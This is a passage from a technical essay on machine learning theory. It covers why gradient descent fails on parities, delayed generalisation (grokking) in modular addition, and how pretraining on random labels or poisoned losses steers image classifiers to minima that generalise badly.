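G(w)² is the mean squared length of g(x). The same bound holds for the hinge loss and similar classification losses. It applies to any architecture, so using a deeper or wider network does not help unless its G is exponentially large.

The part of the gradient that depends on the target is thus typically at most 2^(−n/2) times G. A batch of B random examples estimates the average gradient with an error of about G/√B, so detecting this part requires averaging over about 2^n examples.

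| Bits n | Examples that leave about 0.001 wrong parities | Target-dependent part of the gradient, relative to G | Examples needed to see it by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 3 × 10^-5 | 10^9 |
| 50 | 60 | 3 × 10^-8 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 110 | 9 × 10^-16 | 10^30 |

At n = 30, sampling error is a bigger obstacle than rounding. Single-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10^-8, so it could still represent the signal. The signal falls below single precision at about n = 48 and below double precision at about n = 106, but sampling error hides it at a much smaller n.

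Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on random parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

The variance bound applies to one setting of the weights at a time, but we can extend it to a whole training run by allowing each gradient an error of up to 1% of G. At n = 30, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most about one parity in 100,000 has a gradient further than this from the average over all targets. For the other parities, the average is within the allowed error, so training can use it and take the same step whichever of them is the target. More than 50,000 steps could pass before the gradients distinguished even half of the parities. At n = 60, more than 10^13 steps could pass.

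This is a version of a classic argument about statistical queries, in which a learner sees only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Kearns showed in 1998 that such a learner needs exponentially many queries to find parities unless the averages are extremely precise. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a similar limit for full gradient descent with random noise. For large n, a network of polynomial size cannot beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10) within 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights, even if the noise variance is as small as 2^(−n/10). At n = 30, 2^(n/10) is only 8, so the theorem concerns much larger problems. Noise this small would be harmless in the labels, because one could round each label back to +1 or −1.

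ReLU networks of width proportional to n can express every parity, so *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) concludes that full-batch gradient descent cannot learn all functions of such networks in polynomially many steps. This is a worst-case result, and most of those functions may still be easy to learn.

### What a network's own prior would find

The uniform prior over parities is artificial. A network's own prior spreads over all 2^(2^n) classifiers of n bits and gives each parity a tiny share, but the amount of data a sampler needs depends only on the logarithm of that share. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that a single posterior draw has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples exceeds

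N = (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

where p is the prior mass of the true function. This is a precise form of the short-list argument that Pakman and colleagues use for guess-and-check.

Buzaglo and colleagues then bound p for networks in which each weight takes one of Q values, including 0, with equal probability. Suppose that a small "teacher" network computes the target. A wider network computes it too if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the output weights of all the others are 0. With one hidden layer, n inputs, a teacher of width s and a network of width W, this fixes s(n + 1) + W + 1 weights, and so

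log(1/p) ≤ [s(n + 1) + W + 1] · log Q

A small teacher network can compute a parity. In the construction by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each hidden ReLU unit adds up the selected bits, written as 0 or 1, and subtracts a threshold. A weighted sum of three such units is positive when the number of 1s among the selected bits equals a particular even number, and zero otherwise. For n = 30, covering the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 takes 48 units, and every weight can be a multiple of ½ between −32 and 31.5, which gives Q = 128 possible values per weight.

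For a network with 300 hidden units, the width in the gradient experiment at n = 30, the bound uses 1,789 weights of 7 bits each. Each parity therefore has a prior mass of at least 2^(−12,523), and about 870,000 examples are enough for a posterior draw to be 99% accurate with 99% probability. That is far more than 40 examples, but less than 0.1% of the billion possible inputs. If the width stays proportional to n, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n² log n.

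The claim that a sampler could learn parities from polynomially many examples is an inference from these two results, because Buzaglo and colleagues prove their theorem for small teachers in general and do not apply it to parities. A Gaussian prior should give a similar count, since small changes to the weights do not flip the sign of the parity network's output on any binary input, but this is also an inference.

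A network with 300 hidden units has about 9,600 weights, too few to memorise 870,000 labels, so a run that misses the parity does not fit the data and does not count towards the selection ratio. In a wider network, such a run might fit. With n = 100, 50,000 hidden units and Q = 512, the network has 5.1 million weights. Given 4.5 million examples, the theorem implies that, almost certainly, at most about 1 in 10^3,000 of the weight settings that fit them are wrong on more than 10% of inputs. If lazy training fitted the examples, it would almost always end at one of these rare settings, because the symmetry bound on kernels keeps its predictions close to chance. This argument does not establish whether training at this width would fit 4.5 million labels.

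### Gradients that do find dense parities

Gradients of individual examples contain much more information than their average. Abbe and Sandon construct networks on which SGD with one example per step can imitate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. On such a network, SGD learns parities and tolerates a small amount of noise. The starting weights do not depend on the target, but they are far from random. They set up subnetworks that compute and use the weight updates to write to memory. The construction shows what SGD can do in principle, but is little evidence about networks that start from random weights.

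Small batches can preserve this information too. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that a learner can reconstruct individual examples from averages over batches of size b, provided it can choose what to average and the precision is finer than 1/(2b). Very small steps remove the advantage. Abbe and Sandon show that accuracy on parities falls towards chance if one lowers the learning rate, lengthens training in proportion and adds a little noise to the weights, as long as the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights.

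Whether gradient descent learns a parity can depend on the distribution of the random starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues study the full parity, the product of all n bits, in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024). In their setting, a network with one hidden layer learns it in polynomially many steps if each weight into the hidden layer starts at +1 or −1 at random. With Gaussian starting weights, they prove that noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss (minus the product of output and label) is no better than guessing after polynomially many steps. The same failure occurs for every other parity of at least half the bits.

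Weights of ±1 help because the sum entering a hidden unit is then n − 2r, where r is the number of positions in which the input differs from the weights. The full parity of the input depends only on whether r is even or odd, up to a sign fixed by the weights. Each unit's sum therefore determines the label, and the output layer only has to learn the mapping between them. With a ReLU clipped at 5, about n² hidden units are enough to learn the parity in one full gradient step on the output weights. This relation does not hold for Gaussian weights. It does persist when small Gaussian perturbations are added to the ±1 weights, and Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that training still succeeds when the perturbations have standard deviation at most of order 1/n.

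The variance bound cannot explain why gradient descent fails on the full parity, because it averages over many possible targets and here there is only one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a learner could just output a fixed target, so any hardness result for one must depend on the algorithm and the model. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues instead compare the initial gradient on the true labels with the gradient on random labels. If the two are exponentially close, and some further conditions hold, the trained network does little better than chance. The counting argument still shows that a polynomial number of examples is enough for the sampler under a Gaussian prior, so gradient descent fails because of how it searches, not because it lacks data.

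### The cost of finding what the data determine

Gaussian elimination, a much simpler algorithm, finds parities quickly. With bits and labels written as 0 or 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, and the unknowns indicate which bits belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination solves 40 such equations in 30 unknowns with a few tens of thousands of bit operations. When several subsets fit, picking one at random gives an exact draw from the posterior under the uniform prior, so sampling from that posterior takes little compute.

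Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. If one label in ten is wrong, each label still carries about 0.53 bits of information, so somewhat more than 57 examples can identify a subset of 30 bits. But researchers widely assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn noisy parities as n grows, and *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) bases a hardness proof on this assumption. If they are right, every efficient method would fail on noisy parities when n is large, even with enough data to determine the answer.

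Sampling from a network's own posterior takes a lot of computation even without noise. For the network with 300 hidden units, the prior-mass bound guarantees only that guess-and-check needs at most about 2^12,523 draws on average, while trying every parity on 30 bits takes about a billion attempts. Abbe and Sandon note that finding weights that fit a dataset is NP-hard in general.

An efficient posterior sampler that works for every dataset is unlikely to exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a class of small threshold networks that, under cryptographic assumptions about lattices, no efficient method can learn on every input distribution, even if it may output any efficient predictor. By Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, an efficient posterior sampler would learn these networks from polynomially many examples, so under the same assumptions no such sampler exists for all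 datasets. The comparison on parities therefore sets gradient descent against an idealized sampler that uses data well but may need an infeasible amount of computation.

### Single-index models and reused examples

In single-index models, the gap is usually polynomial instead of exponential. The label is φ(u·x), where x is a Gaussian input with d entries and u is an unknown direction. Since u has d entries, on the order of d examples can determine it, but SGD that uses each example only once often needs many more. How many depends on the *information exponent* k, which *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) defines as the index of the first non-zero coefficient in φ's expansion in Hermite polynomials. After the constant, the Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on.

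As with the product of three bits, the signal at a random start is weak. It is proportional to the (k − 1)th power of a neuron's overlap with u. That overlap is about 1/√d, so detecting the signal takes about d^(k−1) examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary SGD needs roughly d^max(k−1,1) steps. Ignoring constants, that is about a million examples for φ(z) = z³ − 3z and d = 1,000, compared with a statistical limit of about a thousand.

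The gap can also be exponential. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem by Shamir showing that, for periodic φ, the variance of the gradient across target functions falls exponentially with both the dimension and the number of oscillations.

Using each example twice can nearly close the polynomial gap. The first gradient step on an example changes the weights in proportion to its label y, so the neuron's input on that example also shifts in proportion to y. The second gradient multiplies y by a function of the shifted input, so it contains higher powers of y. For y = z³ − 3z with z = u·x, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324. The cubed label is therefore linearly correlated with z, which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

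*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) uses the term "generative exponent" for the lowest information exponent that one can reach by transforming the label. This quantity can govern learning in such cases. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) gives it as 1 for z³ − 3z, so about d examples are enough. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network that reuses batches learns any polynomial φ to error ε from about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof applies when the layers are trained separately and batches are reused on a particular schedule. It does not show whether ordinary training over several passes is equally efficient.

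The step size matters as well as the number of passes. Each extra power of y comes with a factor of the learning rate, so these terms vanish as the steps shrink. This fits the observation in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that the best known bounds for full-batch gradient flow, which reuses all the data with infinitesimal steps, still depend on the information exponent. Reuse may also help in other ways. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds an advantage for full-batch training with an activation of generative exponent 2, where transforming the labels would not remove a factor of log d from the number of examples needed.

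For parities, transforming the label does not help. The label is always +1 or −1, so y² is constant and y³ equals y.

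## Modular addition: what delayed generalisation says about the posterior

Gradient training may never learn a dense parity, however many examples it gets. It usually does learn modular addition, but long after it has fitted the training set. The task is to compute the remainder when x + y is divided by a prime p, with each number given only as an arbitrary symbol. For p = 67 there are 4,489 possible pairs of numbers. A small transformer trained on half of them soon gets all 2,244 right, while its accuracy on the rest stays low. After many more training steps, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%.

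Power and co-authors reported delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that generalising can take orders of magnitude more steps than memorising. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) notes that generalising also requires a minimum amount of training data, which depends on the task.

In 2023, Nanda and co-authors worked out how a one-layer transformer computes the answer. It represents each number as an angle, at a few frequencies k, and combines the angles so that the score of a candidate answer c is roughly a sum of terms

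cos(2πk(x + y − c)/p)

Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct remainder. This Fourier circuit forms gradually, and much of it is in place before test accuracy jumps.

### One posterior, two functions

The training set never changes, so the posterior over functions that fit it exactly doesn't either. But the function the network computes changes during training. Suppose that 99% of runs have memorised the data at step 500 and 99% have generalised by step 5,000. The posterior cannot give more than half of its probability to both groups of functions, so the trained networks must differ from typical posterior samples at one or both of these steps. If the posterior gives 99.9% of its probability to functions that generalise, then memorising functions are about a thousand times more common at step 500 than under the posterior. If it gives only 0.1% to functions that generalise, then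 those functions are about a thousand times more common at step 5,000 than under the posterior.

When training stops matters a great deal on this task. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first pass without training errors, and if they did so here they would record only memorising functions.

The number of possible functions doesn't show whether the posterior favours the true rule or the wrong functions taken together. There are 67^2,245 ways to answer the test sums, about 10^4,100, and only one is entirely right. A random network that fits the training data might be far more likely to compute the true rule than any particular wrong function, but still be more likely to compute some wrong function than the true rule.

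### How much volume the solutions occupy

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the two groups by mapping entropy, or log-volume, across training loss and test accuracy for a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 weights. It estimates entropy with a version of the Wang-Landau method that moves continuous weights like particles instead of flipping binary weights. Each map took 20 to 80 million updates, and each million updates took about 100 GPU-hours.

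For x + y and x² + y modulo 67, the typical network with a low training loss generalised well. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step (weight decay), started far from this equilibrium and approached it only as they grokked. This suggests that the mismatch with the posterior comes early, during memorisation. For x³ + xy² + y, neither the trained networks nor the typical low-loss network generalised, although some settings reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% by chance.

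The volume did not dip between the memorising and generalising networks, so a bottleneck does not explain the long delay. The paper instead compares the delay to the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly freezes into a disordered state before its molecules can arrange themselves, and then relaxes very slowly. Training may likewise lower the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in an atypical state, where the gradients are too small to move it out quickly.

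These volumes are not quite posterior probabilities. The sampler counted all weight settings within fixed bounds equally, and nearly all of a high-dimensional box lies far from its centre. If each weight ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, the weight vector would typically have a length of about 134. The same paper also measured entropy with the length fixed at 30. This is closer to a Gaussian prior, since nearly all draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.065 have about that length. The typical low-loss network also generalised at this length, but fixing the length removed most of the grokking delay, and AdamW's accuracy stayed only slightly below the typical accuracy at each loss.

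Small weights are not necessary for generalising, however. The paper's own optimiser, WanD, adds noise and steers away from training losses it has already visited. It learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but with almost no memorising phase, while the length of the weight vector rose to about 175. A hybrid of the two learned x² + y nearly three times as efficiently as AdamW alone. (That comparison is not a fair one, because the hybrid used the test accuracy to decide how to mix the two methods.)

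### Random walk or steady drift

If grokking is relaxation towards the largest volume, we might expect the weights to move randomly. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes it as a random walk through the weight settings that fit the training data, from narrow regions into a wide one that contains the rule.

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights in 20 training runs on x² + y modulo 67. The distance a layer's weights moved in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 by the end of training. They also added tiny random noise to copies of the same network, and copies that branched off after memorisation stayed close together for a long time. The weights' path was almost straight while the network memorised, and became less straight only after the network had generalised.

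Chan and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a glass. They used the full training set at every step, so the added noise was the only source of randomness in the updates. The slow, straight path looks more like a drift down a gentle slope, which weight decay could provide, than a random walk. However, 20 passes are too few to show whether the path bends over thousands.

Their intervention is better evidence for the volume account. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they swapped a random 1% of the weights within each layer and rejected swaps that pushed the loss above its initial value. This shortened the delay substantially, and large Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Random disturbances should shorten the delay if generalising networks occupy most of the volume nearby.

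### Learning coefficients of the two solutions

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) distinguish which solution the posterior favours from when training moves to it. They rank solutions by the local learning coefficient λ. Among solutions that fit equally well, those with lower λ have more posterior mass. Their network has 2p inputs, K hidden units that square their weighted sums, and p outputs.

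They derive λ in two idealised cases. In a network that has learned features, each hidden unit has 3p weights. One direction per unit has no effect, because larger input weights can cancel against smaller output weights. If nothing else is redundant,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For a memorising network, they freeze the hidden layer at its random initial values and count only the output weights. When K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², this gives

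p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

In their main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024. The formula for learned features then gives about 80,900, while the memorising range runs from about 2,800 to 27,100. Taken at face value, the formulas favour memorisation. The order is certain to reverse only if the trained network behaves as if it had at most 35 distinct hidden units. Cullen and colleagues warn that their late-stage value is a generic reference and that trained networks may fall below it. The memorising range also leaves out the hidden weights, so the two results are not directly comparable.

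The measurements support the proposed ranking better than the formulas do. Across 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined while test accuracy climbed and training accuracy barely changed. The estimates used only training data. They varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so only the trend at fixed settings is informative. The average curvature of the loss, a more common measure of flatness, followed λ until the network had generalised. After that, curvature rose while λ continued to fall.

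### More data is not more training

For n examples, the posterior mass near a solution with average loss L is, to leading order, exp(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n

If one solution has a loss higher by 0.01 but a coefficient lower by 20, the posterior favours it up to about 20,000 examples and favours the better fit after that. This switch is a Bayesian phase transition, which happens as the dataset grows, whereas grokking happens with n fixed. Another pass through the same sums adds no evidence, so it cannot move the posterior from one solution to the other. The direction also differs. In this example more data favours the more complex solution, but a grokking network moves to the one Cullen and colleagues regard as simpler.

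The formula is also an approximation for large n. With p = 53 there are only 2,809 possible addition problems, which is less than λ in most of these cases, so the formula can't give reliable odds here.

Training time does resemble sample size in one respect, because solutions with a low λ take up a growing share of the remaining volume as the permitted loss falls. A network that stayed typical for its loss throughout training would drift towards them. But according to the entropy measurements, AdamW is far from equilibrium during memorisation, so this shift alone cannot determine when a network groks.

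More data also shortens the time grokking takes. *How to explain grokking* argues that the entropy of the region where the random walk begins falls linearly with the number of examples. The waiting time should therefore fall exponentially, as Power and co-authors observed.

### Does grokking cross a barrier?

Rubin and co-authors described grokking as a first-order transition, like the freezing of water, in two-layer networks that learn from a teacher network. The memorising and generalising states are separate minima of a free energy, which combines loss and entropy, and training has to cross the barrier between them. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* rejects this account because its entropy maps show no barrier, but suggests that differences in architecture and data may explain the disagreement. A map with only two coordinates can also miss a barrier that a third would reveal.

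Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested for a transition by varying the size of the problem, as physicists do. They trained one transformer design on addition modulo many primes and varied the fraction of sums in the training set, with 50 seeds per condition. For each run they measured the share of variation in the hidden representation that lay along the five directions with the most variation. This share rose with the training fraction, and rose more sharply for larger primes. In a genuine transition, the curves of a related statistic for different primes should cross at a common point. They did, at a training fraction of about 0.39, or 0.42 in a denser follow-up with primes up to 397.

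A model in which fluctuations keep growing with p fitted much better than one in which they level off. The evidence on the type of transition was mixed. One statistic pointed to a first-order transition at the largest primes, but the runs did not split into the two distinct groups expected if two states coexist.

This transition occurs as the amount of data changes, so it does not show what happens during a single run. It may not be a transition in the posterior either. Bi and colleagues trained for at most 40,000 steps, and if the delay grows exponentially as data become scarcer, a fixed step limit can produce a sharp boundary by itself. A rough count also suggests that the posterior's boundary would move as p grows. The number of weights that represent the numbers grows in proportion to p, while a fixed fraction of the sums grows as p². By the reasoning behind Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem,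 a sampler should therefore need a shrinking fraction of the sums once p is large. Bi and colleagues found no significant change in the boundary with p, although their primes may be too small to show one.

### Fast fitting and slow features

The dynamical account explains the delay without referring to volumes. Kumar and co-authors proposed that the network first fits the data in the lazy regime, using nearly fixed features that suit the task badly, and learns better features later. Lyu and co-authors proved that such a delay can occur when training starts from large weights and uses weak weight decay. Training is then biased early on towards a kernel-like solution and later towards one with small weights.

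Once the data fit, the loss gradient is close to zero and weight decay can dominate. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) models this stage as weight decay plus the small corrections that keep the training loss near zero. The relaxation time is then proportional to

1/(learning rate × weight decay)

In the glass paper's addition runs, AdamW used a learning rate of 0.003 and a weight decay of 1. At these settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e in about 333 steps. The network generalised after about 2,000 steps, so weight decay had time to act. Cullen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, at which the same shrinkage would take a billion steps. Unless their optimiser amplified small gradients, as Adam does, weight decay is unlikely to have caused generalisation in their runs.

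Evidence on whether grokking needs regularisation is mixed. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), networks without regularisation tended to stay at solutions that memorise the training data. *Grokking modular arithmetic* cites an argument that networks trained with Adam can generalise without regularisation only after a "slingshot", a sudden explosion of the training loss.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give a solvable model that groks without either. Each input contains one weak feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and d random features that have nothing to do with the label. The model is linear in the input, but the coefficient of the useful feature is a product uv of two weights. Let θ = εuv be that feature's contribution to the prediction. If u and v start equal and there is no weight decay, the random features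 settle first and θ then follows approximately

dθ/dt = 2εq θ(1 − θ)

Here q is the share of the variance in the training labels that the random features cannot fit, about 1 − d/n. The same compound growth makes small singular values slow to appear in matrix factorisation.

In one of their experiments, n is 400, d is 360 and ε is 0.01. By a rough calculation, the random features alone can get about 99.9% of the training labels right, and θ then grows on a time scale of about 500 units. With weight decay of strength w, θ ends at 1 − w/(εq), or at zero if that value is negative. A strength of 0.001 is therefore enough to prevent generalisation altogether, and this also happens in their simulation.

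If there are more random features than examples, the features can fit the labels exactly, which leaves no error to drive learning, and test accuracy stays at 50%. Grokking without weight decay in this model therefore depends on squared error that remains after the predicted labels are correct. The network moves to a solution that fits better, not to one that fits equally well, so a posterior based on squared error would favour that solution too.

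Miller and co-authors observed behaviour similar to grokking in linear regression, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, so it is not limited to ordinary networks. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, one can compute the posterior in a single step, so any delay has to come from fitting the kernel's parameters or from approximating the posterior gradually. A Bayesian model can therefore grok if an optimiser does the inference.

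### Equal accuracy, different weights

If grokking ends in equilibrium, a network that has grokked should resemble a typical sample in ways other than test accuracy. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared one network trained with AdamW with one from the entropy sampler. Both had a weight length of 30 and answered every test sum modulo 67 correctly.

They then extended each network's vocabulary with new symbols and trained it on the 2,244 original training sums together with 500 new examples. The new inputs were random in one condition and followed an arithmetic rule modulo 37 in the other two. Training stopped when a network got more than 99.8% of the combined set right. The table shows the approximate accuracy on the original test sums after this training, averaged over ten random seeds.

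| New examples | AdamW network | Sampled network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | 84% | above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | 97% | about 100% |

The two networks gave the same answers to all the original sums before the new training, so they computed the same function in the sense that selection ratios use, but they responded differently to further training. A selection ratio of 1 for the addition rule would not show this difference, because many weight settings compute the same function and the ratio does not measure which of them training reaches.

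The matrix that produces the attention queries had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled one. A purely random 128 by 128 matrix has an effective rank of about 103. The sampled network thus seems to combine the structure needed for addition with otherwise nearly random weights, as one would expect of a typical point in a large volume. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra directions leave room for new information, but they have not tested whether high rank causes the robustness.

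The design limits the conclusion in three ways. Fixing the weight length had largely removed the delay, and the AdamW network trained for only 120 passes, so that network is not a clear example of late grokking. Its training loss was also lower than the sampled network's (about 0.14 versus 0.37). There was only one starting network of each type, so the ten seeds measure variation in the new training but not differences among AdamW networks.

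### Observations that would separate the accounts

The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for a network that is already a typical posterior sample. If AdamW relaxes towards the posterior, further training on the original sums should leave the network typical. If AdamW has its own preferred solutions, the network should become less typical while its answers stay the same. To test this, one could train many sampled networks on the original sums with AdamW, keeping the weight length at 30, and check whether the rank of the query matrix falls from 97 towards 2. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the rank fell to 68 during AdamW training on the random examples. This hints that it might also fall on the original sums, although the new labels may have caused the drop.

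Another test would be to vary noise and weight decay independently and measure the delay. If weight decay causes a steady drift, halving the decay should double the delay, and adding noise should have little effect. If the process is a random walk, more noise should shorten the delay even when the decay stays the same. Chan and colleagues' swaps show that large disturbances help, but not whether noise or decay sets the delay in ordinary training.

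One could test which function the posterior favours by using a training fraction just below Bi and colleagues' boundary, where 40,000 steps of training usually fail to produce the structured representation. As in the experiment proposed for parities, a Langevin sampler could start from both memorising solutions and solutions that implement the rule, with the same prior for each. If all the runs end up memorising, the posterior favours memorisation at that sample size and longer training should not help. If they all end at the rule, the data are sufficient and the trained networks had not trained for long enough. If the runs stay where they started, the experiment would not settle which function the posterior favours.

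## Networks steered to solutions that generalise badly

A network's history can also determine which function later training ends at and how well that function generalises. Two networks that had learned modular addition responded differently to further training.

### Pretraining on random labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained image classifiers in two stages. They first trained a network until it had memorised copies of each training image, where each copy had a random subset of its pixels blanked out and a random label. They then trained the network on the original images with the correct labels. Both stages used SGD without data augmentation, momentum or L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

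On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet trained this way classified every training image correctly but only 56.0% of the test images. The same network trained from ordinary random weights also fitted every training image, and classified 84.8% of the test images correctly. During the second stage, the pretrained network's weights moved a distance equal to about 20% of the length of its final weight vector, compared with 95% for the network that started from random weights.

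Both networks have the same architecture and fit the same labelled images, so the posterior over exact fits is the same for both. Their average accuracies differ by 28.8 points. By the same reasoning as for Peleg and Hein's networks, turning at least one of the two distributions of outcomes into the posterior would require moving at least 14.4% of its probability between functions, though the experiment does not show which distribution that is. It also gives no selection ratio for ordinary training, because the optimiser probability covers only runs that start from the prior. But it shows that vanilla SGD is not biased strongly enough towards its usual solutions to reach them from every starting point.

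Liu and colleagues then added the three omitted techniques in every combination. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Added to vanilla SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| L2 regularisation | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and L2 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
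| L2 and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, because it makes complicated networks unattractive even when they are far from fitting the data. The momentum result does not fit this explanation well. L2 regularisation changes the prior and augmentation changes the data, so both change the posterior, but momentum does not. It carries part of each step over into the next, so at the strength they used (0.9) a steady gradient moves the weights ten times as far. Yet momentum alone narrowed the gap to 0.2 points, which suggests that much of the problem was that the steps were too small to leave the starting region. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of their paper, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), also thought it went too far in claiming that explicit regularisation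 is stronger than implicit bias, and asked how far the learning rate could replace explicit regularisation.

Noise in the labels can undo the damage too. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, rebuilt the bad start and reached 48% test accuracy with zero training loss. Mini-batch SGD would stay there, because its noise vanishes at an exact fit. When they instead flipped labels at random with probability 0.2 during training, test accuracy rose to within 1% of the ordinary baseline, without augmentation or weight decay. They prove that, from a start near a minimum of the training loss L, label noise leads SGD close to a stationary point of

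L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B

Here η is the learning rate, σ the noise strength and B the batch size. For small steps, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. In this theory, momentum of 0.9 makes λ ten times larger.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the same kind of pretraining on random labels also made vanilla SGD do worse in adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered images. But random labels can also help. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found that pretraining on them aligns the weights with the main directions of variation in the images and can speed up later training on other data, though specialisation in the later layers can hide this benefit.

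### Networks trained to fail on other images

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, reached bad solutions from ordinary random weights by "poisoning" the loss:

L = (1 − β) · mean over training images of [−log p] + β · mean over poison images of [−log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and β is the share of poison images in each batch. The loss is low when the network classifies the training images correctly and the poison images wrongly. On photographs of house numbers, normal and poisoned training both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the normal network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. In a small two-dimensional problem, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from points along a normal SGD run and found bad solutions close to every point, so SGD passes near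 bad solutions throughout training without ending at them.

They then measured the volume around each solution in which the training loss stays below 0.1. For the house numbers, the volumes around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. A modest difference in width can produce such a gap, because volume grows as the radius to the power of the number of weights. Their ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 270,000 weights, so making a region 9% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^10,000.

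Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 3.4 million weights, using local volume around the trained network. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, but it had the larger one for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the poison images also diverged sharply. Until then the poison had mainly slowed learning, and a network that has learned little occupies a large volume. These comparisons are therefore informative only when the networks fit the training data about equally well.

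We should also expect some reduction in volume because poisoning adds examples that the network must fit. The networks that fit both the training set and the poison set are a subset of those that fit the training set, so their total prior mass cannot be larger. A fairer comparison adds the same number of correctly labelled examples instead of the poisoned ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* made this comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the correct examples also reduced the volume, but by much less.

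### How far the volume estimates can be trusted

Huang and colleagues, whose estimator Scherlis and Belrose adapted, raise each distance to the region's edge to the power n (the number of weights) and average the results. This average is right in expectation, but according to Scherlis and Belrose, it is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small.

An ellipsoid shows why. Suppose half of its semi-axes have length 1 and the other half 10. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is their geometric mean, about 3.16. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go, so almost every sampled distance is close to 1.41. With a million weights, the estimate is too low by about 350,000 orders of magnitude, and drawing more directions hardly helps. A large overestimate is very unlikely, because by Markov's inequality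 the chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m.

The estimates are therefore lower bounds, and they do not establish which volume is larger, because the poisoned network's estimate could be further below its true value. For an ellipsoid, the typical sampled distance depends only on the average curvature, the same quantity that fell under label noise. The plain estimates are thus fairly reliable evidence that poisoned networks are more sensitive to random changes in their weights, but weaker evidence about volume.

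Two checks make it less likely that these results are artefacts. Scherlis and Belrose found that the poisoned network had a smaller volume both with plain sampling and with their correction for flat directions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the main trends were generally the same at other loss thresholds and with 50 directions instead of 500. But both studies measure the region around one network at a time, while the posterior depends on the total volume of all the networks that fit the data and generalise badly.

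### Small volumes that more data make typical

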